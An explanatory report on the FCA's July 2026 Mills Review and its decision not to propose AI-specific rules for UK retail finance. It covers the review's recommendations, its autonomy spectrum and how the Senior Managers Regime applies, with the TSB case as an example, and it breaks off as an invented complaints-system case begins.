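# The Mills Review of July 2026 and the choice not to write new AI rules for UK financial firms

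## What was the Mills Review, and what does "no new AI rules" mean?

The Mills Review is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) may change retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published it on 6 July 2026 under the title *AI and the future of retail financial services*. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led the review. "Retail" here covers the bank and savings accounts, loans, mortgages, insurance, pensions and investments that individuals and small businesses buy. His brief did not include dealing between banks and funds.

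The main finding on regulation in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) was that the existing framework "remains sound". None of its seven recommendations to the FCA is a rulebook for AI. Two days later, the trade publication Compliance Week ran Neil Hodge's *No new rules as U.K. financial services sector champions AI* (2026). Omar Salem had taken nearly the opposite view in the newspaper City AM on 7 July. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* (2026), he interpreted the same report as a significant shift away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

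Both headlines are defensible. UK financial firms already work under a large body of rules that apply whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model does the work. Mills left those rules unchanged, so banks that use AI neither gained nor lost obligations on 6 July. But he also asked the FCA to explain the rules, monitor how firms use AI, and examine AI services that the rules don't cover. How much "no new rules" means depends on who can make rules in the UK and what counts as a rule.

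### Who can make a rule

The FCA makes and enforces rules on how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers to check that they hold enough capital and manage their risks well enough to survive a bad year. A high-street bank answers to both regulators, while a firm of financial advisers answers only to the FCA. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, is responsible for the legislation both regulators work under. It defines the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. It also designates critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators can then oversee these suppliers directly.

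The Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors the stability of the whole financial system, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes its role on AI as analytical and advisory, with no direct rule-making power. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law and the Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition law across all sectors, including finance. Mills points out that the UK has no dedicated AI regulator or cross-sector AI statute.

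This division limits the FCA's power to make AI-specific rules, meaning binding requirements that apply to a firm because it uses AI. The FCA could write such rules for the firms it authorises, but it could not extend them on its own to general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the Treasury sets the regulatory perimeter and the FCA can only recommend changes to it. The FCA's position also does not commit the Bank of England. In the week before the Review came out, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden signalled for the first time a need for bespoke AI regulation, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). She was concerned about the risk to the financial system from agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act with little human input.

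### Rules, guidance and examples of practice

The FCA has several ways of telling firms what it expects, and they differ in legal force. It makes binding rules under powers that Parliament granted in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and sets them out in its Handbook. Before making a rule, it must normally consult and publish an estimate of the costs and benefits. A firm that breaks a rule may face a fine, restrictions on its business or an order to compensate customers. One rule requires a firm advising a client on investments to recommend only what is suitable for that client, whether or not software produced the recommendation. An AI-specific rule might instead require a person to check every loan refusal that an AI model produces.

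The FCA uses formal guidance to explain how it reads a rule or a statute. Firms do not have to follow guidance and can comply with the underlying rule in some other way, but the FCA's policy is not to act against a firm for conduct in line with guidance that was current at the time. Mills cites two pieces of guidance that matter for AI. The Perimeter Guidance Manual explains which activities need authorisation. FG22/5 explains the Consumer Duty, which has required firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Guidance cannot add a duty that the rule lacks, but the FCA's reading of a rule as broad as "deliver good outcomes" can change a good deal in practice.

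A good and poor practice publication is even less formal. It describes what firms do well and badly under existing rules and creates no new ones. In its press release on the Review, the FCA said it would publish one on AI later in 2026, having asked firms what works, where they struggle and where they want more clarity. The FCA could not fine a firm on the basis of such a publication alone, but a firm whose practice resembles a poor example should still expect its supervisor to ask about the rule behind the example.

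Non-binding guidance can affect firms almost as much as binding rules. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out how it expects banks to manage the risks of the models they use. The statement is not a rule, but Addleshaw Goddard says it has "enforcement bite". A regulator can therefore keep its promise of no new rules and still expect many new things of firms.

### How Mills did the work

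The FCA's Board commissioned the report, and the FCA announced it on 27 January 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the FCA invited views on how AI could evolve and what that might mean for firms, markets, consumers and regulators. The call for views closed on 24 February, about four weeks after it opened, according to the FCA's project page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

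The review drew 140 written submissions. Contributors to the project included firms, trade bodies, consumer groups, technology providers and organisations abroad. In March, FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds with both regular users of AI and people who had barely tried it. In April, the research company Yonder Consulting surveyed about 5,000 people with a bank account about how they use AI for their finances and how much they trust it. Mills's team also compared how other countries regulate AI, and held meetings and roundtables with industry, academics and regulators.

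The FCA had said before the review began that it did not intend to introduce AI-specific rules, and it repeated this on the day it launched the project, as Reuters' *UK regulator kicks off review on impact of AI on retail finance* (2026) reported. The law firm A&O Shearman's bulletin on the launch, *Mills review* (2026), likewise records that the FCA would rely on existing rules, which it thought mitigated many of the risks. Mills was also an insider. In his foreword he calls himself an "almost former regulator" and says he was proud to help build the FCA's outcomes-based approach, in which rules state the result a firm must achieve and let the firm choose the method.

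Mills may still be right, and by his own summary, respondents also broadly supported the existing framework. But an FCA director's agreement with the FCA's standing policy is weaker evidence for that policy than the same conclusion from an outside body would have been.

### Advice to the FCA

The FCA does not have to act on any of Mills's recommendations, as a Reuters report in Insurance Journal noted. In his foreword, Mills leaves the decisions to the FCA Board and Executive, and he words most of his recommendations as things the FCA "should consider" doing.

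Some commentators have described the review's recommendations as FCA commitments. A&O Shearman's client note *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the FCA "will review" the perimeter within three to six months, but Mills had only recommended this and the FCA had not announced it. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, John Allan of the Investment Association, the trade body for fund managers, praised the FCA's "commitment" to secure the perimeter. The FCA's press release lists the seven recommendations as matters for the Board and Executive to consider and contains no such commitment.

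On publication day, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said its recommendations build on work the FCA was already doing. He neither accepted nor rejected any of them. He also defended the FCA's approach to AI, which he said has been critical to keeping pace with a changing environment. That approach relies on the Consumer Duty and on the Senior Managers Regime, the rules that make named individuals in a firm personally accountable for areas of its business.

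The chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had given his own view twelve days earlier, at an industry event where he also announced that the Review was coming. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said that legislation will never keep up with the technology. He said the FCA would still need detailed rules in some areas, but that in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". He did not say which areas he meant, so his speech leaves more room for new rules than the Compliance Week headline suggests. The FCA may already favour one of the recommendations. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the launch event that it expects to move towards the AI-enabled model of supervision that Mills proposed.

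### The seven recommendations

Mills advised the FCA to consider the following:

1. **Perimeter.** Study the general-purpose AI tools that people use for financial questions and that sit outside FCA regulation, within three to six months.
2. **Coordination.** Work more closely with other authorities, at home and abroad, on AI risks that spread across firms.
3. **Autonomous AI.** Monitor the move towards it, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply.
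4. **AI Lab.** Scale up the FCA unit in which firms experiment with AI, so that the FCA can assess models for itself.
5. **Agentic finance.** Set expectations for how an AI agent proves whom it acts for and what it may do, and for who is liable.
6. **Supervision.** Use AI to detect problems within and across firms, while FCA staff keep the decisions.
7. **Public service.** Convene the development of a free AI-enabled service that gives people reliable financial information and guidance.

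Most of the list concerns what the FCA should do, so a firm reading it on 6 July would have found little it had to change immediately.

### The autonomy spectrum

Mills's confidence in the existing rules depends on how much an AI system does by itself. He describes this with a five-level autonomy spectrum, citing a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named after the human's role, so at the "consultant" level the AI consults the human. Mills illustrates the levels with savings products. Suppose a woman has £8,000 in an account that pays very little interest.

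As an operator (level 1), she uses the AI as a tool. She asks it what a notice account is, or has it summarise a bank's terms, and does everything else herself. As a collaborator (level 2), she works through the choice with it. The AI compares accounts, and when she mentions that she may need the money by spring, it drops the ones that lock savings away for a year. As a consultant (level 3), she lets the AI take the lead. It draws up a plan for the switch and asks about her preferences, but she still decides. As an approver (level 4), she leaves the AI to fill in the application and set up the transfer, then authorises it. As an observer (level 5), she sets limits in advance, perhaps a minimum balance and a list of acceptable banks. Within those limits, the AI moves the money whenever it finds a better rate, and it keeps a log that she can read afterwards.

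The £8,000 may end up in the same account at every level, but the levels differ in when she made her choice and what proof of it anyone could later produce. If the AI misreads a withdrawal penalty at level 1, she has a chance to notice before she acts. At level 5, she may learn of the penalty from the log after she has paid it, and the only consent on record is the general permission she gave at the start. This is why Mills expects early questions about accuracy to give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress.

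The same scale applies inside firms, where the human might be a loan officer or a claims handler. Mills judges that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well up to level 3, become harder to apply at level 4 and come under real pressure at level 5. He finds that the regulatory perimeter starts to become unclear earlier, at level 2, when AI begins to shape which options a consumer sees. The operational resilience rules require firms to identify their important services and test that they can keep disruption within tolerable limits. He finds that these rules already face some difficulty at level 1, because so many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

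Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. The levels on his spectrum are descriptions more than measurements. The same assistant can explain a term at level 1 and prepare a transfer at level 4, so a firm cannot always settle its position by assigning its product a single level.

### What Mills proposed and what he did not

The law firm Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) correctly reports that Mills proposed neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform of the existing framework. He left the Senior Managers Regime, the Consumer Duty and the operational resilience rules in place, mainly because he thinks rules written around outcomes can still work when technology changes.

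He proposed instead that the FCA clarify how its current rules apply to AI. For instance, it would explain what "reasonable steps" a senior manager must take to prevent regulatory breaches when an AI system does much of the work. The FCA would also track how far firms and consumers move along the spectrum, and study general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), it would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government change the perimeter, and keeping the current approach. So far, the proposal is only to find out whether the perimeter needs to change, although International Adviser's headline referred to "proposed changes to regulatory perimeters".

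Parts of the review are harder to describe as "no new rules". Mills advises the FCA to consider asking the government for stronger powers over critical third parties, and for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority now uses against large technology platforms. A power is not a rule, but a regulator has little reason to ask for a power it never expects to use. Mills also writes that certain frameworks "will require adaptation" if systems move beyond level 4 towards full autonomy. On publication day, the Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers reported him as saying that the existing rulebook will need to evolve. His advice against new rules applies to AI as firms mostly use it now, with a person still making or approving the decision.

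The recommendation on agentic finance comes closest to an AI-specific requirement. Mills wants the FCA to consider defining minimum conditions for AI agents that act for consumers, including valid instructions and a mandate that the consumer can revoke. He describes a "trusted agent protocol" that firms would need to follow when building agents, but recommends developing standards through the FCA's work on Open Finance, a scheme for sharing customers' financial data securely between providers. He says either option should build on existing foundations and not create a new regime. Whether the result would amount to new rules depends on the form the FCA chose. A voluntary industry standard would bind nobody. If the FCA made the standard a condition of access to Open Finance data, every firm that wanted its agents to use that data would have to comply because it uses AI.

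## Why did the Review not propose AI-specific rules?

The FCA already had a policy of not writing an AI rulebook, and Mills endorsed it. He gives four main reasons across his report. The existing rules do not depend on any particular technology. The firms and groups that responded to his consultation wanted those rules explained, not changed. AI is changing too fast for anyone to write good rules about it now. Finally, firms that know how the current rules apply will adopt AI with more confidence, which should help the economy grow. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and Mills relies on the consultation responses in particular more than they justify.

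### The position Mills inherited

In October 2022, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), a discussion paper usually called DP5/22. In the foreword, three officials asked whether regulators could manage AI by clarifying the existing framework or needed a new approach. They leaned towards clarification, but they also asked which existing rules they could extend to cover AI better, and wrote that they might need to intervene further. One of the three was Sheldon Mills, then the FCA's executive director for consumers and competition, who took up the same question in his 2026 Review.

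The regulators summarised the responses a year later in a feedback statement, the FCA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023). Both later used it to support their approach. In a 2024 letter to the government, the Bank of England wrote that the feedback confirmed its framework was well equipped to capture firms' use of AI. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 likewise cites general support among respondents for rules that focus on outcomes and do not single out technologies.

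The *AI Update* already contained most of the reasoning that Mills later used. In it, the FCA explained that its rules do not usually require or prohibit specific technologies, that firms can apply outcomes-based rules to new technology more easily than detailed rules, and that many AI risks are not unique to AI. The FCA also cited a principle in its founding statute that a burden on firms should be proportionate to the expected benefits. But it said it would keep under review whether the existing rules needed amending.

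By September 2025 the FCA had hardened its position. "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI," it wrote on a web page that A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes new webpage on its approach to AI* (2025) dates to 9 September. Rathi repeated this in December at a Financial Times banking summit. According to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025), he said that the technology's frontier was moving "every three to six months". He also told the banks that the FCA would not come after them every time something went wrong. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) connects his remarks with the evidence the FCA had recently given to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which later criticised the FCA's approach.

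Rathi's reluctance to write rules extends beyond AI. In a podcast interview reported in City AM's *FCA chief: We can't solve every problem with new rules*, he said the move to outcomes-based regulation would mean fewer rules in future because the FCA expects to rely more on the Consumer Duty. An AI rulebook would have gone against the FCA's overall direction.

The FCA formally reopened the question in its January 2026 engagement paper. According to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*, the FCA asked whether the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime remained fit for purpose. But it had already said publicly what answer it expected.

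### Rules that do not depend on the technology

The Mills Review argues that the FCA's main regimes can cope with AI because they were designed "to flex across changing business models". For example, an insurer's pricing model might learn to charge more to customers who never shop around. The Consumer Duty requires the insurer to offer fair value whether a model or an actuary sets the prices, so the FCA can object without a specific rule about pricing models.

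Omar Salem, a financial regulation lawyer at Fox Williams, doubts that the FCA is as neutral about technology as it claims. *The FCA's refusal to regulate AI is pushing the problem onto City firms*, his article, points out that the regulator already has specific requirements for algorithmic trading, cloud outsourcing, social media and IT security. He sees no reason why AI should be so different. The *AI Update* partly answers this objection, since it says only that the FCA's rules do not "usually" mandate or prohibit technologies. The FCA's better defence is that a technology deserves its own rules when it creates a risk that the general rules miss, and that AI mostly enlarges familiar risks, such as firms exploiting customers' inertia.

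That defence is weaker for risks that arise between firms. Suppose four lenders license the same underlying model, and the model misjudges people with seasonal jobs. A fruit picker whom one lender turns down will probably get the same answer from the other three, though each lender may have tested its own system carefully and followed every rule that applies to it. Mills recognises this kind of risk, and one of his examples is lenders withdrawing together from a group of customers. He wants the authorities to monitor it and coordinate their response, and he is open to new powers if that is not enough.

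The Mills Review also describes the regulatory framework in two ways. Its executive summary presents the framework as a system that can adapt as businesses change. The conclusion to its chapter on regulation says the framework was designed for "human-intermediated financial services", in which people make and approve the decisions, and adds that "AI changes this." Both descriptions can be true, because some requirements depend on human involvement more than others. A requirement to deliver fair value does not mention people, so it can still apply when AI sets the price. A requirement that a named manager control part of a business is harder to apply to AI, because it assumes that the manager can see what is happening there and step in. This fits the Review's finding that the main conduct regimes come under strain at the upper levels of autonomy.

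The FCA commissioned the review to consider AI that, it says on its project page, will come to "initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters". The claim that the framework can adapt is least tested for this kind of AI and best supported for the AI that most firms run today.

The method also has a gap. Mills tests each existing regime against the five levels of autonomy to find where it starts to work less well, but his chapter on regulation does not test a draft AI rule in the same way. Finding that the existing rules work well enough does not settle whether an extra rule would protect customers better, or what it would cost. The proportionality principle fills part of this gap by requiring anyone who wants a new rule to show that its benefits justify the burden, but nobody can show this for a rule that has not been drafted.

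### What the respondents asked for

The Review received 140 responses. Mills writes in his summary that respondents "did not seek changes to this system" and wanted clarity on how to interpret it as they used more AI. He adds that no firm argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility.

The value of this evidence depends on who the 140 were, but the annex summarising their responses doesn't name them or show how many were banks, insurers, technology companies or consumer groups. The percentages it gives are hard to use. Around 71% of firms, for instance, had strongly negative views about the lack of a "data feedback loop", but Mills doesn't give the number of firms. He also reports "around 75% certainty" among respondents that the market would fragment, which could mean that three-quarters of them expected it or that they were on average 75% sure. Support for the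 existing framework matters most here, but he gives no figure for it and describes it only as broad.

If many of the respondents were regulated firms, their answer is not surprising. New AI rules would add to their staff costs and paperwork and delay their products, so most of them would probably prefer the current rules whether or not those rules protect customers well. The process may have skewed the responses further towards that view. A bank with a policy team can answer an engagement paper in four weeks more easily than a debt advice charity can. Even a charity that found the time had little reason to argue for AI rules that the FCA had just said it did not plan to write.

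But firms do not always oppose regulation. A large bank may welcome a rule that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't, and a compliance officer may prefer a precise instruction to a broad duty. The regulators published DP5/22 partly because a forum of experts from finance, technology and academia had made clear that the private sector wanted them to help firms adopt AI safely. Firms therefore had reasons to ask for AI rules and a chance to do so, but by Mills's account they did not. Responses to the 2022 consultation, held while the question was still open, also generally supported the existing approach. This is some corroboration, although the same kinds of organisation probably answered both times.

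The request for clarity is also hard to interpret. Salem calls it an "iron law" that people ask for more detail when a regulator writes principles, and complain that it is too prescriptive when it writes detailed rules. A firm that asks the FCA to explain what "reasonable steps" means for an AI system wants something more specific than the current text. It would presumably prefer guidance to a new rule, but it has not said that the current text is enough.

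The annex reports more concern than the executive summary. In it, Mills records a "relatively strong view" that the existing frameworks will become more difficult to apply as AI spreads. Respondents expected difficulty showing that customers understood a product or got fair value when decisions were personalised and kept changing. Many firms said they expect to remain responsible for outcomes but have little sight of, or control over, the models they buy. Others were concerned that general-purpose tools now offer something close to regulated advice without the regulation. Respondents could have these concerns without wanting an AI rulebook, since a rule can be hard to apply and still be the right rule. But the phrase "did not seek changes" alone understates their concern.

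Consumer advisers and advocacy groups went further and told Mills of multiple cases in which harm had already happened. In some, people had made poor financial decisions because AI gave them inaccurate or incomplete information. Mills does not report how many cases there were, how much money people lost or, most importantly, which tools they had used. If the bad information came from ChatGPT or a similar assistant, an AI rule for regulated firms would not have prevented the loss, because the FCA's rules for firms do not bind the companies behind those assistants. The cases would then support Mills's proposal to study general-purpose tools, but would be little evidence on whether banks need AI rules. If the information came from a bank's own chatbot, someone would need to find out whether the bank had broken an existing rule or there was a gap in the rules.

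Mills also had evidence from consumers. In the Yonder survey, 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong when AI was involved in financial services, and many people in the focus groups assumed that safeguards already existed. This evidence shows that "respondents" and "the public" are different groups, since the public's main worry was about protection, while firms wanted help with interpretation. It doesn't show that the public wanted AI-specific rules, because people might be content with protection from the ordinary ones.

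### The speed of AI

In his foreword, Mills calls the pace of change "the surprise of this Review". He counts more than 20 frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) and hundreds of smaller variants released since he started work in late 2025. According to METR, a research group he cites, the length of software task that a leading model can finish alone about half the time rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. He accepts that the groundwork for safe adoption must speed up, but he does not think that the FCA or anyone else should "rush to write rules".

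A rule written for one use of AI could be out of date by the time it took effect. If the FCA had proposed in early 2024 that a member of staff must read every AI-written reply before a customer receives it, the rule would have been sensible for a bank using AI to draft letters. By the time the FCA had consulted, costed the proposal and given firms time to prepare, some firms would have been testing AI that talks to customers on the phone, where there is no draft to read. Those firms would have had to give up the new service or ask for an exemption.

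Rathi's preferred example is the European Union, which passed a detailed AI Act and then paused parts of it. Gerace (2025) reported in *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says* that Rathi thought the EU had moved too early and that premature rules risk becoming outdated. The pause is ambiguous evidence for this, because lawmakers may delay a rule either because it has become obsolete or because firms or the authorities are not ready.

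Rapid change in AI is a good reason to avoid rules about how the technology works, but a much weaker reason to avoid every rule that mentions it. For example, a rule could require firms to record each action an AI agent takes on a customer's account and give the customer a copy on request. This rule would be AI-specific because it would apply only to firms that use such agents. But it specifies a result, so the release of 20 more frontier models would not make it out of date. The FCA expects the Consumer Duty to survive rapid change because it is broad, and a broad rule about AI could survive for the same reason.

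The most persuasive reply is that an AI-specific rule has to define AI, which is hard to do well. In DP5/22 the regulators had already explored whether a regulatory definition was worth having. A narrow definition would miss the next kind of system, while a wide one would include the credit-scoring models that lenders have used for years without much trouble. Mills notes that companies already apply the word "agentic" to old rules-based software with little real autonomy, so people would disagree about which systems a rule for "agentic" systems covered. A broad AI rule may well also add little to the Consumer Duty, but that objection would hold even if AI stopped improving.

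Waiting also has drawbacks, because firms are building AI into their systems now, and rebuilding those systems in 2029 would cost more than building them differently today. Guidance can go out of date too, although the FCA can replace it more quickly than a rule. Mills seems to accept some of this. His third recommendation is that the FCA make its rulemaking processes more responsive to AI, which would make little sense if rules could never keep up.

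In his June speech, Rathi cited Buy Now Pay Later, the short-term credit offered at online checkouts, to show that a regulator can act before the law changes. He said the product took about six years to come within the regulatory perimeter and that the FCA intervened before then. But the law did eventually change, so the FCA's early action was at best a temporary measure until new regulation arrived.

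### Growth, certainty and adoption

The FCA's three operational objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system, and promote competition in consumers' interests. It also has a secondary objective to help the UK economy compete internationally and grow over the coming years. The FCA should pursue growth while advancing its main objectives, not at their expense. Growth is still prominent in its case against AI rules. On its web page about AI, the FCA states that relying on existing frameworks is the best way to support UK growth and competitiveness when a technology is moving fast.

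Mills argues that if firms know how the Consumer Duty applies to AI, they will innovate more and the UK will attract more investment. He makes a similar point about senior managers. An insurance executive who may have to answer personally for a failure will hesitate to approve an AI claims system until she knows what checks the FCA would consider adequate. Once she knows, she can judge the system on its merits.

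This is plausible, but it is an argument for certainty, which rules can also provide. Taking the firms' side, Salem writes that detailed rules reassure a firm that it will be compliant if it follows them. Under the FCA's approach, each firm has to go through the Handbook and work out for itself what applies, and may later find the regulator judging its choices with hindsight. He also expects the FCA to end up imposing AI requirements anyway when it authorises new firms or supervises existing ones, where outsiders can't see or compare them. His example of the problem is automated financial advice, which people have discussed for years but which is still not widely available. He thinks a clearer framework might help.

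However, a detailed rule gives certainty only in the situations its drafters foresaw, and it brings compliance costs even to firms that were already careful. Mills prefers clarification in an attempt to get most of the certainty without those costs. This is reasonable, but he offers no measurement to show that it will work. His annex on economic growth includes estimates that £300 billion sits in accounts paying little interest and that greater financial inclusion could be worth about £6.4 billion a year. These figures indicate what the economy might gain if people managed their money better or had fuller access to financial services, but they do not compare growth with and without AI-specific rules.

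Mills reports that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level in 2026 and that 40% had reached more advanced stages, which he describes as scaling or transformation. Both figures come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge's business school. The centre surveyed firms around the world, in wholesale as well as retail finance, so the 81% is not specific to the UK or to the retail firms that Mills was reviewing. "At some level" also covers both a bank whose programmers use a coding assistant and one that has rebuilt its lending around AI. Rathi told his June audience that studies suggest more than 80% of financial firms are adopting AI, but he didn't say which studies or which countries.

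Mills gives less evidence on the UK alone. He cites the November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA as background on how recently agentic AI arrived, but does not quote a UK adoption rate from it beside the Cambridge figures. His footnotes also cite a 2026 report by the Financial Services Skills Commission, an industry body, in which 75% of the UK firms surveyed said that AI had affected the skills they needed in 2025. That figure is consistent with widespread use, but it measures hiring and training needs rather than adoption.

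Even a precise UK figure would not show that the FCA's approach had caused the adoption. The firms in the Cambridge survey work under many regulatory regimes, and their combined answers cannot be used to separate the effect of UK rules from that of cheaper and better models. The figures are more useful for describing how firms use AI. The best-established uses are internal, such as software engineering and process automation. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, but mostly in limited roles and under human oversight. This supports Mills's view that the existing rules suit present practice.

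It also suggests that rules are not the only thing holding firms back. Respondents to Mills widely expected firms to remain cautious in high-stakes uses until they were more confident in the systems' reliability and in their own ability to control them, and clearer guidance would not make the systems more accurate.

People in the Yonder survey most often said that clear protections if something went wrong would make them more willing to use AI for their finances (32%), followed by evidence of accuracy and reliability (30%). Convenience mattered less, and 24% said nothing would persuade them. If growth depends on customers using these services as well as firms offering them, a rule that gave customers a dependable remedy could increase adoption, whether or not the rule mentioned AI.

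## Who in a firm answers for what its AI does?

When a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a claim, the bank has to answer for it to the customer and the FCA, just as it would for a clerk's mistake. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive may also have to answer for it and be fined personally. The regime's rules depend on what a particular person did or failed to do, which becomes harder to establish as software takes over more of the work.

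### From appointment to enforcement

The regime dates from 2016. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), confidence in the oversight of finance was low after the financial crisis, and the government at the time thought it needed to put detailed duties into statute.

Before a firm appoints a senior manager, such as a chief operating officer, it checks that the candidate is fit and proper, then applies to the FCA for approval (or, for many posts at banks and insurers, to the PRA). It also draws up a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. If something goes wrong later, this is one of the first documents an investigator will read.

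Once in post, the manager must follow the regulators' conduct rules. Some apply to most staff, while others apply only to senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements.

The FCA can also act under a separate duty in the Financial Services and Markets Act, known as the duty of responsibility. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, a chapter of its Handbook, gives three conditions for doing so:

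1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the firm broke it.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

Regulators must prove that a manager did not act reasonably, as the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the original plan was a "presumption of responsibility" that would have required managers to show that they had acted reasonably, but the present duty replaced it after many people protested that it was unfair. The change matters more with AI than with older systems, because if nobody can reconstruct why a model behaved as it did, the uncertainty will often favour the manager.

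The FCA judges whether a senior manager acted reasonably by asking what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that job and in all the circumstances. It lists 18 considerations, none of which requires technical mastery. A manager who is not an expert should seek an adequate explanation, get independent advice where appropriate, and challenge the information their staff give them.

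The list is written for work that passes between people. It covers whether the manager delegated to "an appropriate person" with the necessary competence and skill, and whether the firm reviewed the performance of each member of staff. It has no matching entry for handing work to software. An AI system would presumably come under the last item, on adequate systems and controls, so the FCA has a basis for action. But the list offers managers more guidance on supervising a deputy than on supervising an AI model.

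The FCA and the PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. In its 2026 analysis of the regime, Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and on the chief risk officer. However, it doubts that the head of claims or lending could avoid responsibility by blaming either of them. An executive whose department uses an AI tool to make decisions about customers may have to show that they took reasonable steps themselves.

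### What reasonable steps meant at TSB

Most of the regulators' past cases predate the wide use of AI, but one concerned a senior manager who relied on a supplier's technology. In April 2018, TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new IT platform over a weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking then failed, along with technology in the branches. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them completely.

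SABIS, an IT company in the same group as TSB, had built the platform and was to run it. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts for the work. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the senior manager responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

TSB had put some services on the platform early, and all of them had run into problems. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS in response. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to him that it was confident it would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Most of the confirmations from SABIS's own critical suppliers also came with work outstanding. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he attested in writing that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The Board relied on his word and did not have the letter in its papers.

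The PRA found in its *Final Notice* (2023) that Abarca had breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business complies with regulatory requirements. It did not use the statutory duty of responsibility. The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his income in the relevant tax year, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

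The technical causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA fined Abarca for accepting the letter as evidence, not for failing to spot these faults. The letter consisted partly of good intentions and expectations, but he needed facts about completed work. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

A manager who buys an AI system can learn from the Abarca case. She does not have to understand the model's internal workings, but she can't treat the supplier's confidence as proof, and she has to look again when early results are poor. The case is a limited guide, though, because Abarca settled and no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The facts he failed to collect also existed, since somebody at SABIS knew which tests were unfinished. An AI supplier may not know how its model will treat an unusual complaint, so the bank may not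 get an answer however hard it presses.

### Where the regime comes under strain

In Mills's view, the regime works well up to level 3 of the autonomy spectrum, though at that level staff may need to challenge the AI's recommendations effectively. Overseeing the process becomes harder at level 4.

The main difficulty comes at level 5, where managers will probably find it hard to produce evidence of "meaningful human control". Mills's glossary defines this as enough real understanding, authority and intervention for people to monitor, challenge and override the system and remain accountable for outcomes. Mills thinks it is clear who is accountable even at this level, but he is concerned about whether that person can do what the role requires. These ratings are his judgement about a stage few firms have reached, so there is little experience to check them against.

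Lenders have assessed loan applications automatically for years, and senior managers have answered for the results, so the lack of a person in each decision cannot be the whole explanation. Mills points out that adding AI to an already automatic process does not change the human's role. But many of the older systems did a narrow job and behaved predictably once installed, so a manager could approve one with a fair idea of what it would do.

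Newer models are more opaque. They can give a convincing answer that is wrong, or different answers to similar questions, and the firm may be unable to show how either arose. That is tolerable when someone is drafting a memo, but much less so when a bank has to explain why it paid one customer and refused another with the same complaint.

Approval can also go out of date. A model's results may get worse even if the model stays the same, because products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour change. Engineers call this drift. Some newer models keep learning from new data after deployment. They may adapt faster to new types of fraud, but Mills accepts that they are harder to test and audit. In both cases, a test on launch day is a poor guide to how the system will perform a year later, so he wants firms to extend model risk management, their routines for checking models, into live monitoring.

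Models bought from suppliers are even harder to inspect. Addleshaw Goddard says detailed checks on a supplier's closed model may be unrealistic in some cases. It also reports evidence to the Treasury Committee that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque tools, particularly the risk of harm to consumers.

### An illustrative case: the complaints system

In this invented case, a bank receives 2,000 complaints a week, most about fees and late payments. It buys an AI system to help, and the senior manager whose Statement of Responsibilities covers complaints approves the purchase.

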